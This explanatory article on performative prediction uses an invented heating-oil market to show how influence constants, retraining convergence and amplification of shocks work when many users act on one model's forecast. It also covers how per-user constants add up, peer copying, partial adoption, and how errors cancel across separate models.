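# How influence constants add up when many users act on one model's forecast

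## What does it mean for a forecast to influence what it predicts?

A forecast influences what it predicts when people act on it and their actions change the outcome. If a newspaper reports that a bank run is likely, some depositors withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely and the forecast more accurate. If a navigation app shows a clear road, drivers take it and the road fills up, which makes the forecast less accurate. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative, a term from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.

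An influence constant is the most that the outcome can move when the forecast moves by one unit. It is hard to judge when one AI model gives the same forecast to thousands of people, because no single person moves the outcome noticeably but all of them together may move it a lot.

Long before machine learning, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon replied with a formal argument that a forecast can still come true after people react to it. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), presents the argument for a single number. The outcome is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and F(p) is the outcome that follows when somebody publishes the forecast p. F(0) cannot be below 0 and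 F(1) cannot be above 1, so if F is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point p = F(p), so the forecast comes true once people have acted on it. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, or, in mathematical terms, a fixed point of F.

The 1954 argument depends on continuity. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning, gives an example without it: the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. No forecast comes true, and a forecaster who always publishes the last outcome as the next forecast alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Even with continuity, the argument shows only that at least one self-consistent forecast exists. There could be several, and the argument doesn't show that anyone would arrive at one.

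### A fuel price that depends on its own forecast

Take an invented example. Ten thousand households heat with oil, and all of them see the same forecast of next month's price, in cents per litre. A higher forecast makes them fill their tanks early, early orders run down the dealers' stocks, and the price goes up. Suppose the result is

F(p) = 20 + 0.8p.

The 20 is the base price, which depends on things like crude oil and weather but not on the forecast. (The formula also gives 20 as the price after a forecast of zero, but it only has to hold for forecasts someone might publish.) The 0.8 is the influence constant, which is a sum over the reactions of all the households. A forecast of 60 produces a price of 68, so it was too low, and a forecast of 150 produces a price of 140, so it was too high. Only a forecast of 100 matches the price it produces.

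For a response that need not be a straight line, the right notion is the Lipschitz constant: the smallest number c for which

|F(p) − F(q)| ≤ c |p − q|

holds for every pair of forecasts p and q. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that the function allows. For a straight line it is just the slope, with the sign dropped.

### Why a constant below 1 is enough

A map with a Lipschitz constant below 1 is called a contraction because it brings any two points closer together. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeatedly applying the map converges to that point from any starting point.

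When c < 1, F has at most one fixed point. If p = F(p) and q = F(q), then |p − q| = |F(p) − F(q)| ≤ c |p − q|, which is only possible if p = q.

To show that a fixed point exists, we start from any forecast p₀ and let each new forecast be the outcome that the last one produced, so that p₁ = F(p₀), p₂ = F(p₁) and so on. Each step is at most c times as long as the step before, so the total length of all the steps is at most |p₁ − p₀| × (1 + c + c² + …) = |p₁ − p₀| / (1 − c). This is finite, so the sequence converges to a limit. Since F is continuous, the limit is a fixed point. Each step multiplies the distance to it by at most c.

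That procedure is the simplest form of retraining, in which the forecaster replaces each forecast with the one that best fits the outcomes it produced. In the fuel market, a forecaster who starts at 60 sees 68 and publishes that, then sees 74.4 and publishes that, and continues through 79.5 and 83.6. The theorem guarantees that the forecasts converge to 100, but with a constant of 0.8 they do so fairly slowly. The gap begins at 40 cents and shrinks by a fifth each month, so it is still above 4 cents after ten months and takes seventeen to fall below one.

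The same constant determines how much the market responds to outside shocks. If crude oil becomes more expensive and the base price rises from 20 to 21 cents, the price goes to 101 while the old forecast of 100 is still in place. The forecaster then raises the forecast by 1, which adds 0.8 to the price, and the next correction adds 0.64. The total increase is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the new self-consistent price is 105. One cent of the increase comes from the shock itself, and the other four come from people's reactions to forecasts.

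The amplification factor 1/(1 − c) rises steeply as c approaches 1. It is 2 when c is 0.5, 10 when c is 0.9, and 100 when c is 0.99. A small error in estimating c can therefore cause a large error in the factor. If we know only that the fuel market's constant is between 0.75 and 0.85, the factor could be anywhere from 4 to 6.7, and the self-consistent price anywhere from 80 to 133.

If a single forecast is one cent too high, it raises that month's price by 0.8 cents, and the effect then dies away. If the forecaster adds one cent too many at every retraining, the forecast settles at 105 cents and the price at 104. The forecast then looks only one cent too high, even though the bias has raised the price by four cents.

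For responses that are not straight lines, 1/(1 − c) is an upper bound on how much feedback multiplies a shock. If a shock of size Δ moves the self-consistent forecast from p to p′, then |p′ − p| ≤ Δ + c |p′ − p|, so |p′ − p| ≤ Δ/(1 − c). The actual shift can be far smaller, because c measures the strength of the feedback but not its direction. If households responded to a high forecast by switching to electric heaters, so that F(p) = 180 − 0.8p, the Lipschitz constant would still be 0.8 and the self-consistent price still 100. A one-cent shock, however, would change the price by only about 0.56 cents.

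### What a constant above 1 does not rule out

By Banach's theorem, a constant below 1 is sufficient for there to be exactly one self-consistent forecast, but it isn't necessary. There can still be exactly one when the constant is above 1.

A straight line with a slope above 1 still has a fixed point, but an unstable one. For example, F(p) = −50 + 1.5p passes through the same point as before, where a forecast of 100 gives a price of 100. A forecast of 101 gives a price of 101.5, and a forecast of 101.5 gives 102.25, so each correction moves the forecast further from 100. Nobody would find the forecast of 100 by retraining, even though it is the only self-consistent one. A straight line can lack a fixed point only if its slope is exactly 1, because it can then run parallel to the diagonal. If it lies on the diagonal instead, every forecast comes true.

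A constant above 1 does not necessarily make retraining fail, either. Suppose F has slope 0.5 everywhere except between forecasts of 110 and 120, where the slope is 1.2, and F(100) = 100. The Lipschitz constant is 1.2, so Banach's theorem does not apply. Still, 100 is the only self-consistent forecast, and retraining converges to it from any start, since above 100 the price always falls between 100 and the forecast. The Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all pairs of forecasts, and here the worst case occurs only between 110 and 120, a range that retraining leaves as it moves toward 100.

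A straight F can cross the diagonal at most once, so F must bend for there to be several self-consistent forecasts. Real responses bend, if only because they have limits. A household can fill its tank only once, and it can put off buying only until the tank is empty. If we cap the steep line so that the price stays at 40 for all forecasts below 60 and at 160 for all forecasts above 140, then 40, 100 and 160 are all self-consistent. A forecast that starts at 101 reaches 160 after eleven retrainings, while one that starts at 99 ends at 40.

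*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smoother example, in which an AI's published probability of a bank run affects the actual probability. The curve relating the two has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Differentiating it gives slopes of 0.4 and 0.64 at the outer two, which are stable, and 1.225 at the middle one, which is unstable. The curve's steepest slope is only about 1.25, so feedback slightly above the threshold of 1 can be enough for the first published probability to determine whether the bank survives. Economists find the same pattern in other markets. In *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (2026), the supply response crosses the diagonal three times. The middle crossing is a threshold between two basins of attraction, so we should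 not expect to observe it as an outcome.

### The machine-learning version

A trained model usually has a list of parameters θ and makes different predictions for different cases. Its makers judge it by a loss ℓ(z; θ), the penalty that parameters θ incur on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues replace the function F with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that the world produces once the model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for all θ.

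To say how strongly the data respond, one needs a distance between distributions. They use the earth mover's distance, W₁: picture each distribution as a pile of sand and find the least work, amount times distance, that turns one pile into the other. The map D is ε-sensitive if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair θ, θ′, where the right-hand side contains the ordinary straight-line distance between parameters. This is again a Lipschitz condition. In the fuel example θ is the forecast itself and D(θ) puts all its sand on the single price 20 + 0.8θ, so ε is 0.8.

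Retraining now means picking the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the data that the last model produced. Two properties of the loss matter. The first is smoothness, with constant β: the gradient of the loss (its slope as the parameters vary) changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data, or in the parameters. The other is strong convexity, with constant γ: seen as a function of the parameters, the loss is a bowl that curves upward at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ. Change the deployed parameters by one unit and the data move by at most ε. That tilts the bowl by at most εβ. In a bowl with curvature γ, such a tilt moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining is therefore a contraction whenever

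ε < γ/β,

and Banach's theorem does the rest: there is exactly one resting point, and the distance to it shrinks by a factor of at least εβ/γ with each retraining. For squared error, (y − θ)², both β and γ equal 2, the threshold is 1, and the fuel market with its 0.8 is below it.

ε by itself is neither large nor small, because it depends on the units of θ. Store the fuel forecast in dollars while prices stay in cents, and ε jumps from 0.8 to 80 although no household behaves differently. The curvature of the loss changes too, and εβ/γ stays at 0.8 provided β covers only the response to the data, as it does in the statement of the theorem that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give.

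Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem is tight in the limited sense that, if any one of its assumptions is dropped, retraining can fail to settle. For ε at or above γ/β, their example is the fuel market with a base of 1. The outcome is then 1 + εθ, which has no fixed point at ε = 1, and for larger ε retraining diverges to infinity. With finite samples in place of the full distribution, their guarantee requires the stricter condition ε < γ/(2β). The fuel market does not meet this condition, but the condition is again only sufficient.

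A penalty on large parameters makes γ larger, which can force convergence but makes the forecast less accurate. If the fuel market has a slope of 1.5 with its base of 20, and we add a penalty of θ² to the squared error, each retraining publishes half of the last price as the new forecast. The procedure then contracts and settles at a forecast of 40, which produces a price of 80. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this sort of regularisation can remove the meaningful equilibria altogether. They also show that, with many parameters confined to a box, finding even an approximate resting point is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. Computer scientists do not expect to solve that problem efficiently. The result holds for squared error and a linear response, but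 it depends on the box, because without it a linear response leaves only a system of linear equations to solve.

### Stable and optimal are different things

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data it produces, with those data held fixed, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. In the fuel market, a forecast of 100 is both stable and optimal because it has no error. The stable and optimal forecasts can differ when a forecast can change how predictable the outcome is.

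Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A visible feature, +1 or −1, tilts the chance of heads up or down from one half by an amount μ, and the forecast tilts it further in its own direction. If the forecaster announces a tilt of θ, the true tilt is μ + εθ. The stable announcement is μ/(1 − ε), the same formula as in the fuel-price example, and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2 and the feature at +1, the stable forecast is a 75 per cent chance of heads, which matches the true chance that results. The optimal forecast is 83 per cent, but the true chance is then only about 77. Its expected squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

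Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this happens with every strictly proper scoring rule (a rule that rewards honest probabilities when forecasts have no influence), not only squared error. For each rule, there is a response with a constant below 1 whose only self-consistent forecast does not earn the best score. A small constant still keeps self-consistent and best-scoring forecasts close, at least when the loss is strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between any stable and any optimal model by 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

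### One constant for everybody

The mathematics is solid, but it is less clear how well the distribution map describes the world. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that the map has no memory, so the same model always gets the same response, as if it were the first one deployed. This assumption fits heating oil poorly, since a household that filled its tank in October has no reason to buy in November, whatever the forecast. Later versions of the theory add a state, and retraining still converges in them under similar conditions. The lack of measurements is a bigger gap. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying one model after another and observing the responses. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a credit-scoring simulation built from about 18,000 real records,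 but they generated the applicants' reactions from a formula in which ε could be adjusted. Retraining settled near the optimum when ε was low and oscillated when it was high.

ε describes the population as a whole. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the framework assumes no particular mechanism behind the shift in the data, even though individual predictions change individual behaviour and the changes add up. Work on several forecasters at once does separate the constant by forecaster. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), for example, replaces the single number with the spectral radius of a matrix. But this work still treats the people who receive the forecasts as one group. In a fuel market with a constant of 0.8, ten thousand households might each react a little, or a hundred might react strongly while the other 9,900 never look at the forecast.

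## How do the constants of individual users combine?

The constants of individual users add up, so ten thousand households that each react a little can have the same total constant as a hundred that react strongly. To derive the rule, we let the households see different forecasts. G(p₁, …, pₙ) is next month's price when household 1 sees the forecast p₁, household 2 sees p₂, and so on up to household n. F is the special case in which every household sees the same forecast, so F(p) = G(p, …, p).

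The per-user constant cᵢ is the most the price can move for each cent of change in household i's forecast when all the other forecasts stay fixed, whatever their values.

### Changing one forecast at a time

Suppose the forecasts change from p₁, …, pₙ to q₁, …, qₙ. Instead of changing them all at once, we change household 1's forecast, then household 2's, and continue until every household has its new one. The change for household i moves the price by at most cᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|, because no other forecast changes at that step. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the first price and the last is no greater than the sum of the steps, so

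|G(q₁, …, qₙ) − G(p₁, …, pₙ)| ≤ c₁ |q₁ − p₁| + … + cₙ |qₙ − pₙ|.

A shared model that publishes one number changes every forecast by the same amount. That amount comes out of the sum as a common factor:

|F(q) − F(p)| ≤ (c₁ + … + cₙ) |q − p|.

The total constant is therefore at most the sum of the per-user constants. If a forecast one cent higher makes a household order enough extra oil to raise the price by 0.00008 cents, then 10,000 such households have a total of 0.8. If each household raised the price by 0.00012 cents instead, the total would be 1.2, above the threshold of 1. The difference of 0.00004 cents per household is too small to notice, but if the price responds linearly to the forecast, retraining converges with a total of 0.8 and diverges with a total of 1.2.

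The same threshold appears outside retraining. Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast and guarantees how often the outcome falls inside it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies that guarantee when the predictions change the data, and finds it impossible in general once the constant is 1 or more. This constant measures changes in probabilities rather than prices, but it also describes the population as a whole.

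The proof switches households to the new forecast one at a time, so the constants must hold even when some households have the new forecast and others have the old one. A shared model may never produce such a mixed state. An experiment that changes one household's forecast under present conditions tests only the first step. When the outcome depends on a threshold, such as who wins a vote, a later step may have a large effect even if the first has none.

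Game theorists use the same kind of constant. In *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence*, Kearns and Mansour (2002) define a player's influence as the largest change that the player alone can cause in a summary of everyone's actions. The summary can be non-linear and can give players unequal weight. If the summary is the share of n voters who vote yes, each voter has an influence of 1/n. These influences add up to 1, which is how far the share moves when everyone switches from no to yes.

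Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, add up the individual constants in a short proof. They look for a combination of choices in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. They start from an arbitrary combination of choices by n players and let every player switch to the best reply to it. Because the others switch too, a player's reply may no longer be the best. But if each opponent can change a player's payoff by at most ε/2n, the n − 1 opponents together can change it by less than ε/2. This bound applies both to the payoff from the player's new choice and to the payoff from any alternative, so the player could gain less than ε by switching again. The argument needs individual constants that shrink faster than 1/n. If they shrink only as 1/n, their sum does not shrink, and Azrieli and Shmaya construct such games, with very many strategies per player,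 in which no such combination exists for ε = 1/8.

The addition rule also applies in differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. With a privacy parameter of ε, changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any published result by at most e^ε. Changing k records one after another multiplies it by at most e^(kε). An ε of 0.01 protects one person well, since it lets probabilities change by only about 1 per cent, but for a group of 100 it allows a factor of 2.7. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) defines this guarantee for groups, called group privacy, through the same kind of chain, a series of datasets that each differ from the last in at most one record, and shows that the resulting bound cannot in general be improved. However, *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (Bun, Nelson and Stemmer,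 2017) shows that when people randomise their own data independently before handing it over, the privacy loss grows only with about the square root of k, because independent random errors partly cancel.

### When the sum is exact

The sum is exact when the outcome is a linear function of the forecasts and all users push it in the same direction. Economists have built markets like this in the laboratory. In one of them, six participants forecast the price of a good for 50 rounds, and the price in each round is

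20/21 × (average forecast + 3),

plus a small random term. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, replaced the human participants with language models. The participants make the forecasts here instead of receiving them, but the arithmetic is the same. One participant who forecasts 1 unit more raises the average by 1/6 and the price by 0.159. All six together raise it by 0.952, which is six times as much. The random term has a standard deviation of 0.5, so one participant's effect is hard to see in any single round. The amplification factor for the whole market is nevertheless 21.

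The experiment also has a mirror-image version, in which the price is 20/21 × (123 − average forecast). The individual effects are the same size as before, their absolute values add up to 0.952, and the self-consistent price is 60 in both versions. A shock of 1 unit moves that price by 21 units when high forecasts raise the price, but by only about 0.51 when they lower it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 converged quickly, with oscillations, in the mirror-image market and more slowly in the original one. Human participants had shown a similar difference. The total constant cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both versions.

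A total below 1 also does not guarantee that every forecaster settles down. The guarantee covers forecasters who retrain, which in a market like this means repeating the last price. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related market with 15 newer language models. Its slope is 1/1.05, again 0.952, and six agents share it equally. Some models settled on the fundamental price of 60. Others produced bubbles, which the paper defines as prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Trend-following can cause this kind of instability. If all six agents forecast the last known price plus more than 1.05 times the last price change, the swings around 60 grow.

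### When the sum is too high

Now suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 households also have a wood stove. A high forecast makes them switch to wood, which lowers the price of oil. The other 6,000 buy oil early, as before. Every household still has a constant of 0.00008, so the absolute values add up to 0.8. But for each cent of forecast, the early buyers raise the price by 0.48 cents and the stove owners lower it by 0.32 cents, so the signed total is 0.16. A shock to the base price is then multiplied by 1.19 instead of 5.

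A forecaster who publishes one number for everybody needs the signed total. The absolute sum matters if the forecasts can move separately. If a model gave each household its own forecast, it could show the early buyers a price one cent higher and the stove owners a price one cent lower. Everyone would then push the price up, for a total rise of 0.8 cents. The absolute sum is the largest price change possible when each household's forecast moves by at most one cent.

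The signed total is also harder to estimate accurately, because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If the early buyers react 10 per cent more strongly than we thought, their part rises from 0.48 to 0.528, and the signed total rises by 30 per cent, from 0.16 to 0.208. If the stove owners stop paying attention to the forecast, the signed total triples to 0.48, so a forecast's total influence can grow because some people stop using it.

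Even when all users push the outcome in the same direction, the sum of their constants can be far higher than their combined influence. Suppose a dealer auctions the last delivery of the season, each of 10,000 households bids the forecast price it has seen, and the highest bid sets the price. Raising one household's forecast by a cent can raise the price by a cent if that household is the highest bidder, so each household's constant is 1 and the sum is 10,000. But raising all the forecasts by a cent raises the price by only a cent. The sum is too high because each constant describes a worst case, and the worst cases cannot all happen together.

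### A constant that seems to vanish

With many forecasts, a Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure the size of a change to the whole list. Perdomo and colleagues use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a later paper on performative prediction, uses it too. Euclidean distance is a natural choice for a model's parameters, but it can mislead when the list contains one forecast per user.

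When all households in the fuel market again buy early, the market's Euclidean constant is the square root of c₁² + … + cₙ². For 10,000 households at 0.00008 each, this is 0.00008 × 100 = 0.008, which looks a hundred times safer than 0.8. If n households share a total of 0.8 equally, the Euclidean constant is 0.8/√n, which tends to zero as the market grows. But the influence of a shared forecast stays the same, because a one-cent change for every household has a Euclidean length of √n cents.

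| Households | Per-user constant | Euclidean constant | Euclidean length of one cent for everybody | Change in price (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00008 | 0.008 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000008 | 0.0008 | 1,000 | 0.8 |

Comparing 0.008 with 1 is a mistake, which we can avoid by working out all the constants in the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues for the same list of forecasts. If the loss is the squared error summed over all households, the curvature γ is 2, as it was for a single forecast. But when the price changes by one cent, the gradient changes by 2 in each of 10,000 directions, which gives a change of Euclidean length 200. So β is 200, and εβ/γ is 0.008 × 200 / 2 = 0.8. Anyone who kept the β of 2 from the single-forecast case would get 0.008 and wrongly conclude that the feedback hardly matters.

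The simpler measure of a change is the largest amount any one household's forecast moves. A one-cent change for every household then has size 1, and the constant is the absolute sum, 0.8, which we can compare directly with 1. If we instead add up the individual changes, the constant is 0.00008 and the same change has size 10,000, so the product is again 0.8. Azrieli and Shmaya's distance is additive in this way, since it counts how many opponents have changed their strategy.

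Privacy researchers face a similar choice of measure. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), the privacy parameter ρ grows with the square of the group size, so a group of ten has a ρ a hundred times that of one person, while its ε would be only ten times as large. For a system that adds Gaussian noise, this is because ρ is proportional to the square of how far a change in the data moves the result, and ten people can move it ten times as far as one.

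### When households copy one another

A sum of individual constants can also be too low if the constants leave out some of the forecast's indirect effects. Suppose a researcher measures how much more oil each household orders when its forecast rises, and then calculates how those orders affect the price. A household may also order because it sees delivery trucks all along its street, whatever it thinks of the forecast, and the calculation leaves those orders out.

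Let each household's extra order be its own reaction to the forecast plus k times the average extra order of the other households. When the forecast rises by one cent, the direct reactions raise the price by c. Copying adds kc, copying of the copied orders adds k²c, and so on. The total is

c (1 + k + k² + …) = c/(1 − k),

as long as k is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.8 and k = 0.25, the price rises by 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05 + … = 1.07 cents, so copying takes the fuel market past the threshold. Any k above 0.2 would be enough.

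This does not contradict the addition rule. The per-user constant holds the other households' forecasts fixed, but not their orders. If one household's forecast rises by a cent and the others are free to copy its extra order, the price rises by 0.00008/0.75, or about 0.000107 cents. Multiplying this by ten thousand households gives 1.07. The sum is too low only if the researcher also holds the neighbours' behaviour fixed.

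Economists call the factor 1/(1 − k) the social multiplier. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, derive it by comparing two measurements: how strongly a person's behaviour responds to that person's own circumstances, and how strongly a group's average behaviour responds to the group's average circumstances. In a group of N people, the group response is larger by the factor

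(N − 1 + k) / ((N − 1)(1 − k) + k).

With k = 0.25, the factor is 1.25 for two people, 1.32 for ten and 1.33 for ten thousand. In a pair, some of one person's influence on the other comes back to the first, so individual data include part of the feedback. In a large group almost none of it comes back, so a study of how individual households react to their own forecasts would miss nearly all of the copying.

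According to Glaeser and colleagues, big multipliers are unusual unless k is at least about 0.33, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. But a small multiplier can matter when the direct total is already close to 1. With k = 0.1, the fuel market's total rises only from 0.8 to 0.89, but the amplification of a shock to the base price rises from 5 to 9.

The best evidence in the paper on how strongly people copy each other comes from Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random. Glaeser and colleagues found that students had little influence on each other's academic achievement but a good deal on which social groups they joined, with a multiplier of 1.4 for floors of eight students and 2.2 for dormitories of 28. For crime, they estimated multipliers of 1.7 for counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the whole United States, but said they did not necessarily believe there was as much social interaction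 as these figures imply. For wages and education, they estimated 1.67 for local areas and 2.17 for states.

The fuel market reaches the threshold at a multiplier of only 1.25, and all of these estimates are higher. However, they are not about fuel, and outside Dartmouth people chose where to live. Similar people who live near each other behave alike even if nobody copies anybody, and this sorting can bias the estimated multiplier in either direction. Correlations alone don't show whether people copied each other. Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, points out that if we regress people's outcomes on their group's average and nothing else, the coefficient is always 1. If we leave each person out of the average, the coefficient reflects only how alike the group's members are, for whatever reason. Households that all order oil in the same week may have copied each other, but they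 may also have read the same forecast or felt the same cold front.

The estimates for crime and for dormitories rise with the size of the group. If social interaction really causes this rise, a trial in one town would underestimate the total for a whole country, because it would include copying within the town but not between towns. Glaeser and colleagues give the same warning about using city data to predict the effect of a national crime policy.

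The total also depends on what people copy. If households react to the forecasts their neighbours have seen, rather than to their neighbours' orders, the influence passes on only once. The multiplier is then 1 + k, and with k = 0.25 the fuel market's total is exactly 1. Some households might hold back when they see others ordering, perhaps because they expect the rush to pass. k is then negative, and at −0.25 the total falls to 0.64. Economists call actions strategic complements when other people's actions encourage one's own, and strategic substitutes when they discourage it.

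### Unequal users and partial adoption

The proof allows users to have different constants. If 100 of 10,000 households each have a constant of 0.008 and the rest never look at the forecast, the total is 0.8. For a shared forecast, this market behaves exactly like one in which all 10,000 households have a constant of 0.00008. Multiplying the number of users by the largest constant gives a safe upper bound, but here that bound is 80. Multiplying by the average constant gives the correct total, provided the average includes the 9,900 zeros.

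Some constants are zero because people don't receive the forecast. If a share s of the households sees it, and these households react as the others would, the total is s × c. If c is 0.8 and six in ten households see the forecast, the total is 0.48. In the steeper market, where c is 1.2, the total reaches 1 when five in six households see it. A forecaster there could retrain successfully for years as the number of users grows, and then fail, even though neither the model nor how households react has changed. The amplification of shocks would give some warning, since shocks are amplified 2.5 times when half the households see the forecast and 10 times when three quarters do.

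Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, prove a corresponding result for trained models when a share α of the data does not respond to the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ, so the condition for convergence loosens from ε < γ/β to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). The unresponsive data may still drift independently of the model, and the stable model then drifts with it. Lee and Zrnic bound the loss that accumulates because retraining lags behind this drift. With a constant α, their bound contains the amplification factor, here 1/(1 − (1 − α)εβ/γ). A larger unresponsive share makes this factor smaller, but it can also make the stable model drift more.

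The parameter α is a share of the data, which is not always the same as a share of the people. When a bank scores loan applicants, an applicant who has never heard of the scoring model contributes a data point that the model does not affect. In the fuel market, a household that ignores the forecast still pays the price that other households have pushed up. Partial adoption in that market makes the shared price respond less to the forecast.

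The formula s × c fails when the people who adopt a forecast differ from those who don't. If the hundred strongly reacting households are among the first thousand to use it, the total reaches 0.8 at 10 per cent adoption, and further adoption adds nothing. Copying also changes the calculation. When all households react alike and k is 0.25, the total is s × 0.8/0.75, which reaches 1 at about 94 per cent adoption. Households without the forecast contribute to this total because they copy the orders of those that have it.

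## How much cancels when users rely on separate models?

If every household in the fuel market consults a different model and the models' errors are independent, almost all of the error in the price cancels. If the errors are correlated, the part they share remains no matter how many models there are.

The worst case is the same for any number of models. If no forecast is off by more than 10 cents, the addition rule limits the effect on the price to 0.8 × 10 = 8 cents, and the price moves that far when every forecast is 10 cents too high. One bad forecast is enough to cause this when users share a model, but separate models would all have to err together, through coincidence, a common cause, or somebody manipulating all of them. Five independent models, each as likely to be too high as too low, all err in the same direction one time in sixteen, and ten thousand such models almost never do.

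### The variance of the price

Let n models serve equal shares of a market with total constant c, so each model's users have a combined constant of c/n. Model i's forecast has an error eᵢ with mean zero and standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation r. If the price responds linearly, the errors move it by (c/n)(e₁ + … + eₙ).

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so the variance of the price is

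(c²/n²) [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] = c²s² [(1 − r)/n + r].

When r is positive, we can read this as splitting each error into a common error with variance rs² and an individual error with variance (1 − r)s². The common error reaches the price in full. The individual errors partly cancel, and their contribution to the variance shrinks as 1/n.

Suppose each model's forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 cents. With one shared model, the price then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 10 = 8 cents. With 10,000 independent models, one for each household, it is 8/√10,000 = 0.08 cents. With five independent models, each used by 2,000 households, it is 8/√5 = 3.6 cents. The standard deviation of the price falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

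| Correlation between errors | Five models (cents) | 10,000 models (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 4.23 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 6.20 | 5.66 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two models' errors is hard to detect, but with 10,000 models it makes the price error ten times as large as it would be if their errors were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five models to 10,000 reduces the price error by only about half a cent. So once there are more than a few models, the correlation matters more than the number of models. The correlation between real AI models' errors has to be measured.

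Negative correlations between the models' errors would make more of the error cancel, but many models cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. If every pair of n models has the same correlation r, then r cannot be below −1/(n − 1), because a variance cannot be negative. Two models can therefore err in exactly opposite directions (r = −1), but for 10,000 models r can be no lower than about −0.0001.

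Retraining amplifies any bias that doesn't cancel. A forecaster who adds one cent too many at every retraining raises the settled price by four cents, and with several models the average of their biases is also multiplied by four. When the biases have a standard deviation of 10 cents, the settled price has a standard deviation of 40 cents with one shared model, 17.9 cents with five independent models and 0.4 cents with 10,000. These standard deviations are five times as large as those from a single month's errors, but they fall in the same proportion as the number of models grows.

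The errors cancel in the price, but no individual forecast gets better. A household whose forecast is 10 cents too high still buys at the wrong time, whatever the other households see. The cancellation also doesn't reduce the reaction to news that reaches every model. The total constant is unchanged, so cancelling errors doesn't determine whether there is only one self-consistent forecast.

### When the response is not a straight line

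The variance formula assumes a linear response. McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded differences inequality, needs only the per-user constants and independence. Zhao, in *Concentration of measure*, a chapter of lecture notes, proves it in this form: let Z be a function of n independent random inputs, and suppose that changing input i alone changes Z by at most dᵢ. Then the probability that Z exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

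exp(−2t² / (d₁² + … + dₙ²)),

and the same bound holds for falling short of the mean by t or more.

In our example, Z is the price and the inputs are the forecasts, so dᵢ is household i's influence constant times the width of its forecast's possible range. If every forecast is within 10 cents of the right value, that width is 20 cents and each dᵢ is 0.00008 × 20 = 0.0016 cents. The sum of the dᵢ is 16 cents, but the sum of their squares is only 0.0256. The probability that the price differs from its mean by half a cent or more is therefore below one in 100 million.

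With five independent models, each dᵢ is 3.2 cents and the squares add up to 51.2. The probability of a deviation of 5 cents or more is then at most 75 per cent, which is a weak bound. With one shared model, the bound is above 100 per cent and so gives no information.

The proof changes one forecast at a time, like the proof of the addition rule, but it follows the expected price instead of the worst one. We reveal the forecasts in order and recalculate the expected price after each. Revealing forecast i can move the expected price only within an interval of length dᵢ, and the average move is zero because the earlier expectation is the average of the possible new ones. Hoeffding's lemma then shows that the average of exp(u × move) is at most exp(u²dᵢ²/8) for any number u. Multiplying the bounds for all n moves puts d₁² + … + dₙ² in the exponent. Markov's inequality, which limits how often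 a positive quantity can be far above its average, then gives a bound on the probability for each u, and u = 4t/(d₁² + … + dₙ²) gives the lowest bound.

The square root of c₁² + … + cₙ² is the Euclidean constant from the previous section. It was misleading for a shared forecast, but it is the right constant for independent errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 10 cents, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 cents. If the errors are dependent, only the absolute sum of 0.8 remains valid.

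### The effective number of models

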